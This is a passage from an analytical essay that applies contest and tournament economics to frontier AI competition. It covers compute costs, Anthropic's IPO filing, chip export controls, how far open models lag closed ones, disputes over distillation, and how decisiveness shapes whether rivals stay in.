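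When an innovation would benefit both sides even after both have it, each may hold back, hoping the other will pay for it. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues model how the cost of imitation affects this choice. In their model, firms may end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to move, or in preemption, in which each hurries to be first. Firms wait when demand is growing quickly and is volatile. When demand is calmer, a high enough cost of imitation can make them race.

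Sustained competition therefore requires copying fast enough that a follower catches up before the prize stops being worth its costs and, where innovation needs separate investment, slow enough that the leader earns back what it spent. In the example, copying that takes exactly one war meets both requirements. The inventor gets his 11, and his rival's expected gain falls from 25 to 16, which still covers the fixed cost of 10. If the rival failed to copy the gun and the inventor then made a second advance of the same size, the rival's expected gain would fall to 9.5, and he would leave.

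Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) reach a similar conclusion about markets in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. In their model, a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead. They find that a little imitation almost always raises economic growth, because it brings firms level more often and level firms innovate to escape competition. Too much imitation lowers growth. They measure only growth, so their result does not show how much imitation a laggard needs to stay in business.

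The right copying speed also depends on the follower's costs and the size of each advance. A follower whose fixed cost is already sunk can survive a longer lag. With large advances, there may be no speed that works. If the new gun made an army 2.2 times as effective, a rival who had not copied it by the next war would expect to gain less than his fixed cost of 10, so he would stay out of the war. But if he had copied it by then, the inventor would have gained nothing from developing it.

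## Compute costs and who can stay in frontier AI

A follower can save part of the cost of invention by copying, but it still needs chips, buildings and electricity. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its biggest expense was compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. So who can stay in frontier AI depends a good deal on what kind of cost compute is.

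Nobody appears to have published an application of Hoffman's tournament to AI, so the matching of costs below is new and open to dispute. The closest formal work, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), analyzes when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve the self-interest of two rival states. Its model uses the value of moving first and the harm from an AI that nobody controls, rather than Hoffman's costs of entry and effort.

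### Fixed cost or effort?

A developer needs a research team, a data centre and a power connection before it can train any frontier model. These are fixed costs. The compute it devotes to each model is effort, because more compute should improve the model and therefore the developer's chance of leading. The variable cost depends on the price of capital and electricity and on political resistance to each new site.

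This division does not hold at the bottom of the scale, because too little compute produces no frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own AI, describes a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. If a developer needs at least that much to start, the cluster is like a ruler's dockyard, and only compute beyond it counts as effort.

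Counting the computing cluster as a fixed cost can decide whether a second rival stays in. Two equal rivals can both compete for a prize of 100 if each has a fixed cost of 10. If the smallest useful cluster adds 20, raising each rival's fixed cost to 30, the prize would have to be 120 for both to compete, so with a prize of 100 one of them stays out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) has a similar result for AI suppliers. A fixed expense common to all of them doesn't affect their choices while they take part, but a large enough one changes who takes part.

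The minimum cost of competing is also rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the slower rate, a fixed cost of 10 would reach 24 after one year and about 58 after two. Two equal rivals can both afford to compete for a prize of 100 only if each one's fixed cost is at most 25, so one would have to drop out within two years if the prize stayed the same.

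So far the prize has grown. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. Revenue is a rough measure of the prize, since it includes the cost of serving customers and leaves out the later gains investors hope for. But revenue has risen faster than training costs, which may be why rising costs have not yet reduced the number of competitors.

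### Where the money comes from

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the same six months. At most 27 percent went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Only this larger part resembles military effort, because serving customers is a way of collecting the prize.

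Anthropic can move chips between training and serving customers, and it reports more customer demand than it has compute to meet. Training effort therefore costs the company revenue even after it has paid for the chips, and that cost rises with customer demand.

The largest spenders are four technology companies with other sources of profit. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion, with Amazon at $220 billion, Google at $195–205 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at $135–145 billion. The companies rent much of this capacity to others, so these sums overstate what they spend on capacity for their own use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic while competing with it.

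Even these companies can no longer fund their spending from what they earn. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. The four companies lost $900 billion of market value in a day after publishing their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

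If investors become nervous about AI in general, capital costs more for every developer and they all build less. Their odds against one another change only if some pay more than others. Five large technology companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seems to trade at around 8.5 percent. A developer without another business to support it, such as search or retail, thus appears to pay more to borrow.

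It can also sell shares. Anthropic's public offering and a private placement raised $107.3 billion in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and put off its listing until 2027, so its accounts cannot be compared in the same way.

### Contracts and ageing chips

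Even before a developer pays anything, a long contract can work like a sunk cost if the developer owes the payments whether or not it stays in frontier AI.

Anthropic's contracts are mostly of this kind. Tom's Hardware lists deals worth roughly $800 billion, running as late as 2036. Those with Google and Amazon require minimum payments regardless of use, and Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. About $495 billion of that total is in deals that can be ended only in cases such as a default, a breach or a missed delivery. The main exception is a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

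Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the amended November filing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it can comfortably meet the first year's payments. Meeting later payments depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

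Anthropic has committed to years of spending on compute, but its customers have made no matching promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to stay in frontier AI, because leaving would save little. They also make it expensive to slow down. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments if it delayed a model for that reason.

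How much of a company's spending on its own chips is sunk depends on the resale and rental market. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each new generation of chips makes the installed ones obsolete, citing a claim by the chip designer Nvidia that its Blackwell generation can run certain large models with up to 30 times the throughput of the earlier Hopper. As long as somebody will pay to use the older chips, though, leaving them idle costs their owner the lost rent, and the paper itself gives $2 to $3.50 an hour as the going rate for a GPU. This contradicts the paper's claim that leaving a Hopper cluster idle costs its owner nothing because the purchase is already sunk.

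At those rates, renting out 100,000 GPUs around the clock would bring in $1.8–3.1 billion a year before running costs. The cluster costs $3–5 billion, so an owner who left the contest early could recover a good part of it. SpaceXAI is already renting out Nvidia chips while it develops its own models. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, which SpaceXAI would lose if it kept those chips for itself. It presumably expects training on them to be worth less than that.

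If one developer leaves frontier AI, it can limit its losses by renting out its chips. If several leave together because demand for AI has fallen, they would all look for tenants at once, rents would collapse, and they would be unable to recover what they spent on the chips.

New generations of chips limit how long a developer's computing capacity stays competitive. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, which suggests roughly how long both companies expect the chips to be worth having. After that, a developer has to pay for the next generation or leave the frontier, even if its buildings and power connections are still usable.

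### Chip controls and China's costs

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The simplest way to model this is to raise China's variable cost, because Chinese developers must use worse or more expensive chips. If we count the cluster as an entry cost, the controls raise China's fixed cost instead. An outright ban with no substitute would work like Hoffman's cap on the resources a ruler can mobilise. In the table, both countries start with a variable cost of 1 and a fixed cost of 10, and the prize is 100.

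| Effect of the controls on China | China's effort | China's chance | China's net expected gain | US net expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Variable cost rises to 1.5 | 16 | 40% | 6 | 26 |
| Fixed cost rises to 20 | 25 | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| Effort capped at 10 units | 10 | 32% | 12 | 37 |

A cap lowers China's odds of winning more than a higher variable or fixed cost does, but it is unlikely to drive China out, because China also saves the money it cannot spend. China would leave only if the cap fell below about 1.3 units, a twentieth of the effort it would otherwise choose. A higher variable cost leaves China with better odds than a cap does but a smaller gain, and China stays out once that cost passes about 2.16. A higher fixed cost doesn't affect the odds until it reaches 25, when China leaves.

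The export controls forbid the sale and direct shipment of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely, LaC News24 reports. Chinese-made alternatives are one or two generations behind the best Western chips, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Because Chinese companies have these two options, the controls act less as a cap on their computing power and more as an increase in its price.

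Beijing is responsible for part of that price. The US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that China had bought none by spring 2026. Raising one's own costs can make sense only in a contest with many rounds, where the restriction may create a market for domestic chipmakers and so lower the cost of later rounds.

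Graylin doubts that the controls are working. By his account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. He argues for narrower controls and has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he is experienced but hardly neutral. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with unrestricted access to chips. But the shrinking gap shows that a higher cost of compute was not enough to keep them far behind.

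Graylin also describes China's infrastructure build-out as a fraction of America's. A higher price would explain why China installs fewer chips but not why it would spend less, because in the model two rivals competing for the same prize spend the same amount as each other on effort, whatever their costs. If China is also spending much less, either it cannot buy the chips at any price or its developers see a smaller prize. Graylin believes China is more interested in using AI across its economy than in reaching superintelligence first, which would fit the smaller prize.

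### Consent to build

Hoffman's variable cost includes political resistance, and data centres now face some. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes the Democrats who won the US midterm elections in November 2026 as sceptical of data centres, and says that AI arguably helped them win. This is a passing remark in a business report and doesn't establish what decided the elections, but it suggests that national politicians have begun to take up an issue that might once have been confined to disputes over planning permits.

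To expand, a developer needs consent for each new site, so opposition raises the variable cost more than the fixed cost. If opposition affects all American developers equally, it worsens their odds against China but not against each other. If it raised the American cost from 1 to 1.2 while China's stayed at 1.5, for example, China's chance of winning would rise from 40 to 44 percent. Graylin notes that China already adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, which makes up for some of its disadvantage in chips.

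In early modern Europe, rulers took the glory for wars that people without a vote paid for. Americans who live near a proposed data centre can vote, so an American developer may find it harder to keep expanding than a king found it to keep fighting wars, however much money the developer can raise.

### Who has stayed in

All the large American developers were still competing in November 2026, as we would expect if the prize grows faster than costs. The continued participation of Chinese developers is harder to explain. They pay more for chips and face a rising minimum cost, so the model predicts that fewer and fewer of them will take part. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Xiaomi, MiniMax and Zhipu are all in the market. In April 2026, four of the six most-used AI models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, were Chinese.

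Developers of open models may be competing for a smaller prize at a much lower fixed cost. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which frontier models become luxury goods for a minority of customers, while open models, which cost a thousandth as much to develop, serve everyone else. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu, also called Z.AI, can stay in business without having the best model. MiniMax gets roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Zhipu gets over 60 percent from installing models on business customers' premises.

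Graylin, by contrast, puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. If he is right, Chinese developers are in the same contest after all, and copying and more efficient algorithms have cut the cost of taking part. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1–3 billion to train in late 2027. Graylin's view should be easier to judge once it is clear whether Chinese developers can match such models without comparable spending.

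A company can also avoid the fixed cost by starting from somebody else's model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, presented its Composer 2 model as its own, but the model turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Such a company sells AI without paying for a frontier training run, but it depends on others to keep paying for such runs.

### Bankruptcy and subsidy

A company that cannot meet its commitments may go bankrupt and leave its suppliers with part of the loss. Bankruptcy therefore limits how strongly a contract can tie a company to the contest, and the risk of loss gives suppliers a reason to help the company before it fails. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and the buyers in its private placement included Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. If Anthropic failed, several of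 these companies would lose a large customer as well as their investment, which gives them a reason to keep it solvent that Hoffman's rulers did not have with their opponents.

Bankruptcy can make it easier for the next company to enter. A weaker rival that expects to gain 16 before the fixed cost would not build a cluster for 20, but it would enter if a failed competitor's creditors sold it one for 8. The failed company's investors would lose 12, but the country would still have its chips and perhaps as many developers as before.

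A state can keep a loss-making developer alive for as long as taxpayers tolerate it. It may also burden its companies for its own reasons. Graylin describes China's AI companies as fierce commercial rivals that compete more than they coordinate. The state can still direct them when it believes an important national interest is at stake, and it recently pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. A company that does this may lose customers to a local competitor while helping to make the country less dependent on foreign chips.

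For most other states, access to the technology is a bigger obstacle than money. Many governments could find $3–5 billion for a cluster. But Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no state besides the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of the technology, whatever it spends, because one or two suppliers control several of the layers. He adds that these states can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing a frontier model.

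In the model, the value of staying out of the contest effectively adds to the fixed cost, since a state that enters gives it up. If staying out is worth 8, a country with a variable cost of 1.5 against a rival's 1 needs a prize of 112.5 to enter, up from 62.5. For a prize of 100, it would rather stay out and be a customer. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that the capability such a customer can buy cheaply lags behind the systems its adversaries may have. A government that fears such an adversary has less to gain from staying out and may decide to pay for its own frontier model.

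## How fast AI algorithms and models spread

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American leaders with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Copying can keep a weaker rival in a contest if it happens fast enough, and researchers can roughly measure how fast followers catch up in AI.

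### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure how fast AI models spread as a lag in months. They take the best open-weight model on a given day and count the months since the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, was last no better than that. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the lag is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. It doesn't show whether followers copied the leaders or did the research themselves.

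Epoch AI applied this method to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Open models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The estimate is generous to open models, because it treats one as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is statistically significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short, because the index leaves out unreleased closed models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

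Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones can differ by months depending on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models two months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), chose its own tests in advance, some of them not public, and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI also sees the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap.

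Governments care most about how soon anyone can download a model that is good at breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this delay in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

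AISI had not yet tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, which looked like a much bigger advance. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. But it was still well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in the same 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. A single estimate of the lag in AI therefore hides large differences between skills.

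Two later estimates come from people outside government. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers one by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the other, by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who measures the lag on the day an open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when Fable 5.1 was 93 days old, so a lag measured at release is shorter than the average lag over time.

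| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
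| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka in HeadTopics, December 2026 | Open and closed models, on release day | 2–6 months |

The leaders are even closer to one another. The top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 held the top place for what *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. So the lead has been moving between American companies. This suggests none of them can keep a useful method to itself for long, although equally good companies that took turns releasing new models would produce the same pattern without any copying.

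### Ideas, weights and people

Published research spreads ideas, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to reproduce it. Several developers followed within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in steps before answering). Some of them used several times less training compute, according to Epoch. Epoch also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

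The details do not spread with the general ideas, so followers have to find them by experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read about the leaders' methods. Even a follower that knew every detail would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept advancing. Ideas also spread in both directions, since large American developers read what DeepSeek publishes.

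Much of the best data doesn't spread either. Developers on both sides first train their models on largely the same text from the internet. They then refine them in post-training, which needs specialised examples and practice tasks that rivals can't collect online. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate that post-training accounted for 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55 percent by late 2026. If the estimate is right, the part of development that is hardest to copy is growing.

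An open-weight release gives everyone the finished model at once, and the developer can't take it back. Other companies can then adapt it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were based on a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Newcomers can also learn from open models how to build their own. Willison (2025) quotes a remark that many Chinese companies took only six months to get near the best open models, some starting from nothing after DeepSeek's success.

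But the weights don't show how a model was trained, and none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with a full account of its training data. The largest models also need hardware that few people own. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below. So the lag is longer than four months for anyone who can't rent a large machine.

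Employees who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking, but they leave behind the data, code and compute. Most of this movement seems to favour the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. According to the same account, Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute to test ideas than American ones.

 

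Headcounts can be misleading, though, because a few people can take a lot of knowledge with them. Those who did go back include Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. American companies also hire from one another, which may help explain why the lead among them changes so often.

A thief who stole a closed model's weights would get what an open release gives everyone, which is a finished model without the data or skill to make the next one. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive, but the thief would still need the chips to run it. Stolen code or research notes would help less with today's model and more with building its successor. Unlike distillation, theft also works on a model its developer has never offered to customers.

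### The dispute over distillation

Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

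China rejects the distillation accusations and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. They disagree about the use of a rival's model without permission, not about distillation itself, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open model, to generate early training data.

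Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 model with around 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, so the quantity of data was no obstacle.

How well distillation works depends on the skill and the size of the student. R1 scores 97 percent on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, scores 94 percent on MATH and 62 percent on GPQA Diamond. A student with 1.5 billion parameters still scores 84 percent on MATH but only 34 percent on GPQA Diamond. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts. A model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale practice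 by trial and error, and the follower has to build its own training tasks for that.

Given these limits, the agencies' word "core" seems too strong. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which a company that mainly copied answers would have little reason to do. Distillation may still be what brings companies like these within a few months of the leaders.

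The claim will soon be tested. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027 if that is right, other American developers do the same, and distillation matters as much as the agencies believe. However, the defences don't stop distillers from buying logs of conversations that other people have had with a model through legitimate accounts.

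### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Followers also gain from general progress, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money.

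Suppose three developers spend $1,000 million, $100 million and $10 million a year on training, and efficiency triples each year. The table shows what each developer's training would cost at first-year efficiency.

| Yearly budget | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | 1,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| $100 million | 100 | 900 | 8,100 |
| $10 million | 10 | 90 | 810 |

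If a model can find serious flaws in software once its training is worth 800, the largest developer has this ability at the start, the second largest gets it after two years, and the smallest gets it after four. By then the largest developer's training is worth 81,000, and its proportional lead is the same as at the start. Cheaper training therefore doesn't change the odds in a contest where only the ratio of efforts matters.

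The leader loses its advantage if better models stop being more useful. If nothing above 1,000 made any practical difference, all three developers would be level by the fifth year. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give handwritten digit recognition as an example. But where the gain comes only from beating an opponent, as in some financial trading, even a small lead can stay valuable.

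The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. In reality, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret. Both widen the gap, though access to other people's models narrows it.

Estimates of how much language-model algorithms improve each year range from about 3-fold to between 16- and 60-fold, with about 6-fold in between. The estimates differ partly because researchers can mean different things by "the same performance". Epoch found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less compute than ordinary models to match them on GPQA Diamond, and more than 100 times less on MATH.

 

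An estimate also depends on what counts as an algorithm. A narrow definition includes only better ways to train on the same data, while a broad one also includes better data, post-training and distillation. An estimate based on the broad definition measures how quickly a follower can match an existing model, but it is a poor measure of how quickly the leader's own methods improve.

The differences affect how long a follower lags behind the leader. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once its own training becomes ten times as effective. The last column assumes that both sides also quadruple their compute each year, which is roughly how fast the largest training runs have grown since 2010.

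| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with constant compute | Lag if both quadruple compute yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Measured lags of four to eight months fit the broad, high estimates better than the low ones. For example, Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch's data put its training compute at about an eleventh of GPT-5's, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers probably score this well both because they gain a good deal from copying, on top of general progress, and because the benchmarks overstate their abilities.

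Some efficiency gains may be larger for developers with more compute. Epoch gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves more compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new design makes the follower twice as efficient and the leader five times as efficient. A tenfold gap then becomes a 25-fold gap, and in the first row of the table the lag grows from 11 months to nearly 16, even if the leader publishes the design at once. Developers also need a lot of compute to test whether an idea works at scale. But a shortage of compute pushes companies such as DeepSeek to look for savings that richer rivals might not bother with. The Transformer is only one example of a gain that grows with compute, so it is unclear how common such gains are and how much they favour the leaders overall.

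### Whether followers will fall further behind

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argues that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months. Chinese developers have lost access to some rented chips, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder. The article doesn't explain how it arrived at nine months, but it cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has also said the gap may be widening.

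Raschka's comparison, which includes the same two models, finds a much smaller gap, with K3.1 Pro about three months behind in early December. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also doubt that the leaders are pulling away for good. They see a cycle in which followers identify each new advance, work out how it was done and reproduce it. If so, the gap in any single month is a poor guide to the trend. The measurements so far don't settle the matter, since the general lag measured by Epoch grew slightly between 2025 and 2026, while the lag measured by AISI on cyber tasks shrank.

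Secrecy probably slows the spread of AI to China more than between American companies, because American companies can still hire one another's staff. Secrecy also makes the lag harder to measure. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after the release, the lag measured from release dates is six months, but the real lag is nine. During the three months before release, the developer can use the model to help develop its successor, while competitors cannot yet distil it.

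However, a developer earns nothing from customers on a model it withholds, and a company with payments as large as Anthropic's can't afford that for long. A government that had paid for the model would be under less pressure to sell access to it.

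## Whether a lead is decisive and the loser survives

A lead of a few months can be worth very little or almost everything, depending on how decisive the contest is. Most of the examples so far have followed Hoffman in setting decisiveness, the exponent *m* in *z*₁^*m* / (*z*₁^*m* + *z*₂^*m*), at 1. When *m* is higher, a little extra effort improves a side's odds by more, so both sides put in more effort. If they are equal, their odds remain even despite the extra effort.

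Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. At even odds, 1 percent more effort raises a rival's chance of winning by *m*/4 percentage points, which is worth *m*/4. Each rival adds effort until another 1 percent would cost *m*/4, which happens at 25*m* units. If competing also has a fixed cost of *b*, each can expect to gain 50 − 25*m* − *b*. With a fixed cost of 10, both can expect to at least break even only if *m* is at most 1.6.

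The table shows what each rival would expect to gain, after subtracting the fixed cost of 10, if both competed. The last two columns are for the earlier example of rulers with variable costs of 1 and 1.5.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Effort of each equal rival | Gain of each equal rival | Gain of stronger ruler | Gain of weaker ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 32.7 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 26 | 6 |
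| 1.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 | −9 |

The weaker ruler stays out once *m* passes about 1.2, well below the level at which equal rivals would run into trouble. The stronger ruler loses money from greater decisiveness while both compete, but gains 90 once it drives his opponent out.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the result for equal rivals with *m* no higher than 1, a common technical restriction, but the same calculation holds for *m* up to 2. At 2, the rivals' combined spending on effort equals the prize. Above 2, each would have to spend more than the 50 it could expect to win, so it would do better to spend nothing. But the other could then win with almost no effort, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable. Between 1.6 and 2, equal rivals stay in only if part of the fixed cost is already sunk.

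Decisiveness depends partly on luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a 2005 proof by Jia that the contest function follows for any *m* if luck multiplies each side's arms in a particular way. A higher *m* means less luck. If the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio, the rivals may not arm at all, because one gun against none barely changes the odds. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds four possible outcomes in such a contest: peace, submission, insurgency and war. In this analysis, better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often help to end it.

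### When winning pays for the next fight

In Hoffman's tournament, a ruler's defeat in war does not weaken his successor's ability to fight. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* does not make that assumption. In his model, rivals live off the resources they hold, such as land, and divide them between producing and fighting. A side that gains land can therefore put more into the next fight.

Suppose two tribes divide 100 units of land, and one starts with 60 by luck. Each puts the same fraction of its resources into fighting. The contest function earlier gave the chance of winning everything, but here it gives each tribe's share of the land.

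| Decisiveness (*m*) | Larger tribe's land after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 51 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 80 | 96 |

Below 1, the lead fades and the tribes become equal again, but above 1 the lead compounds until the smaller tribe has almost nothing left.

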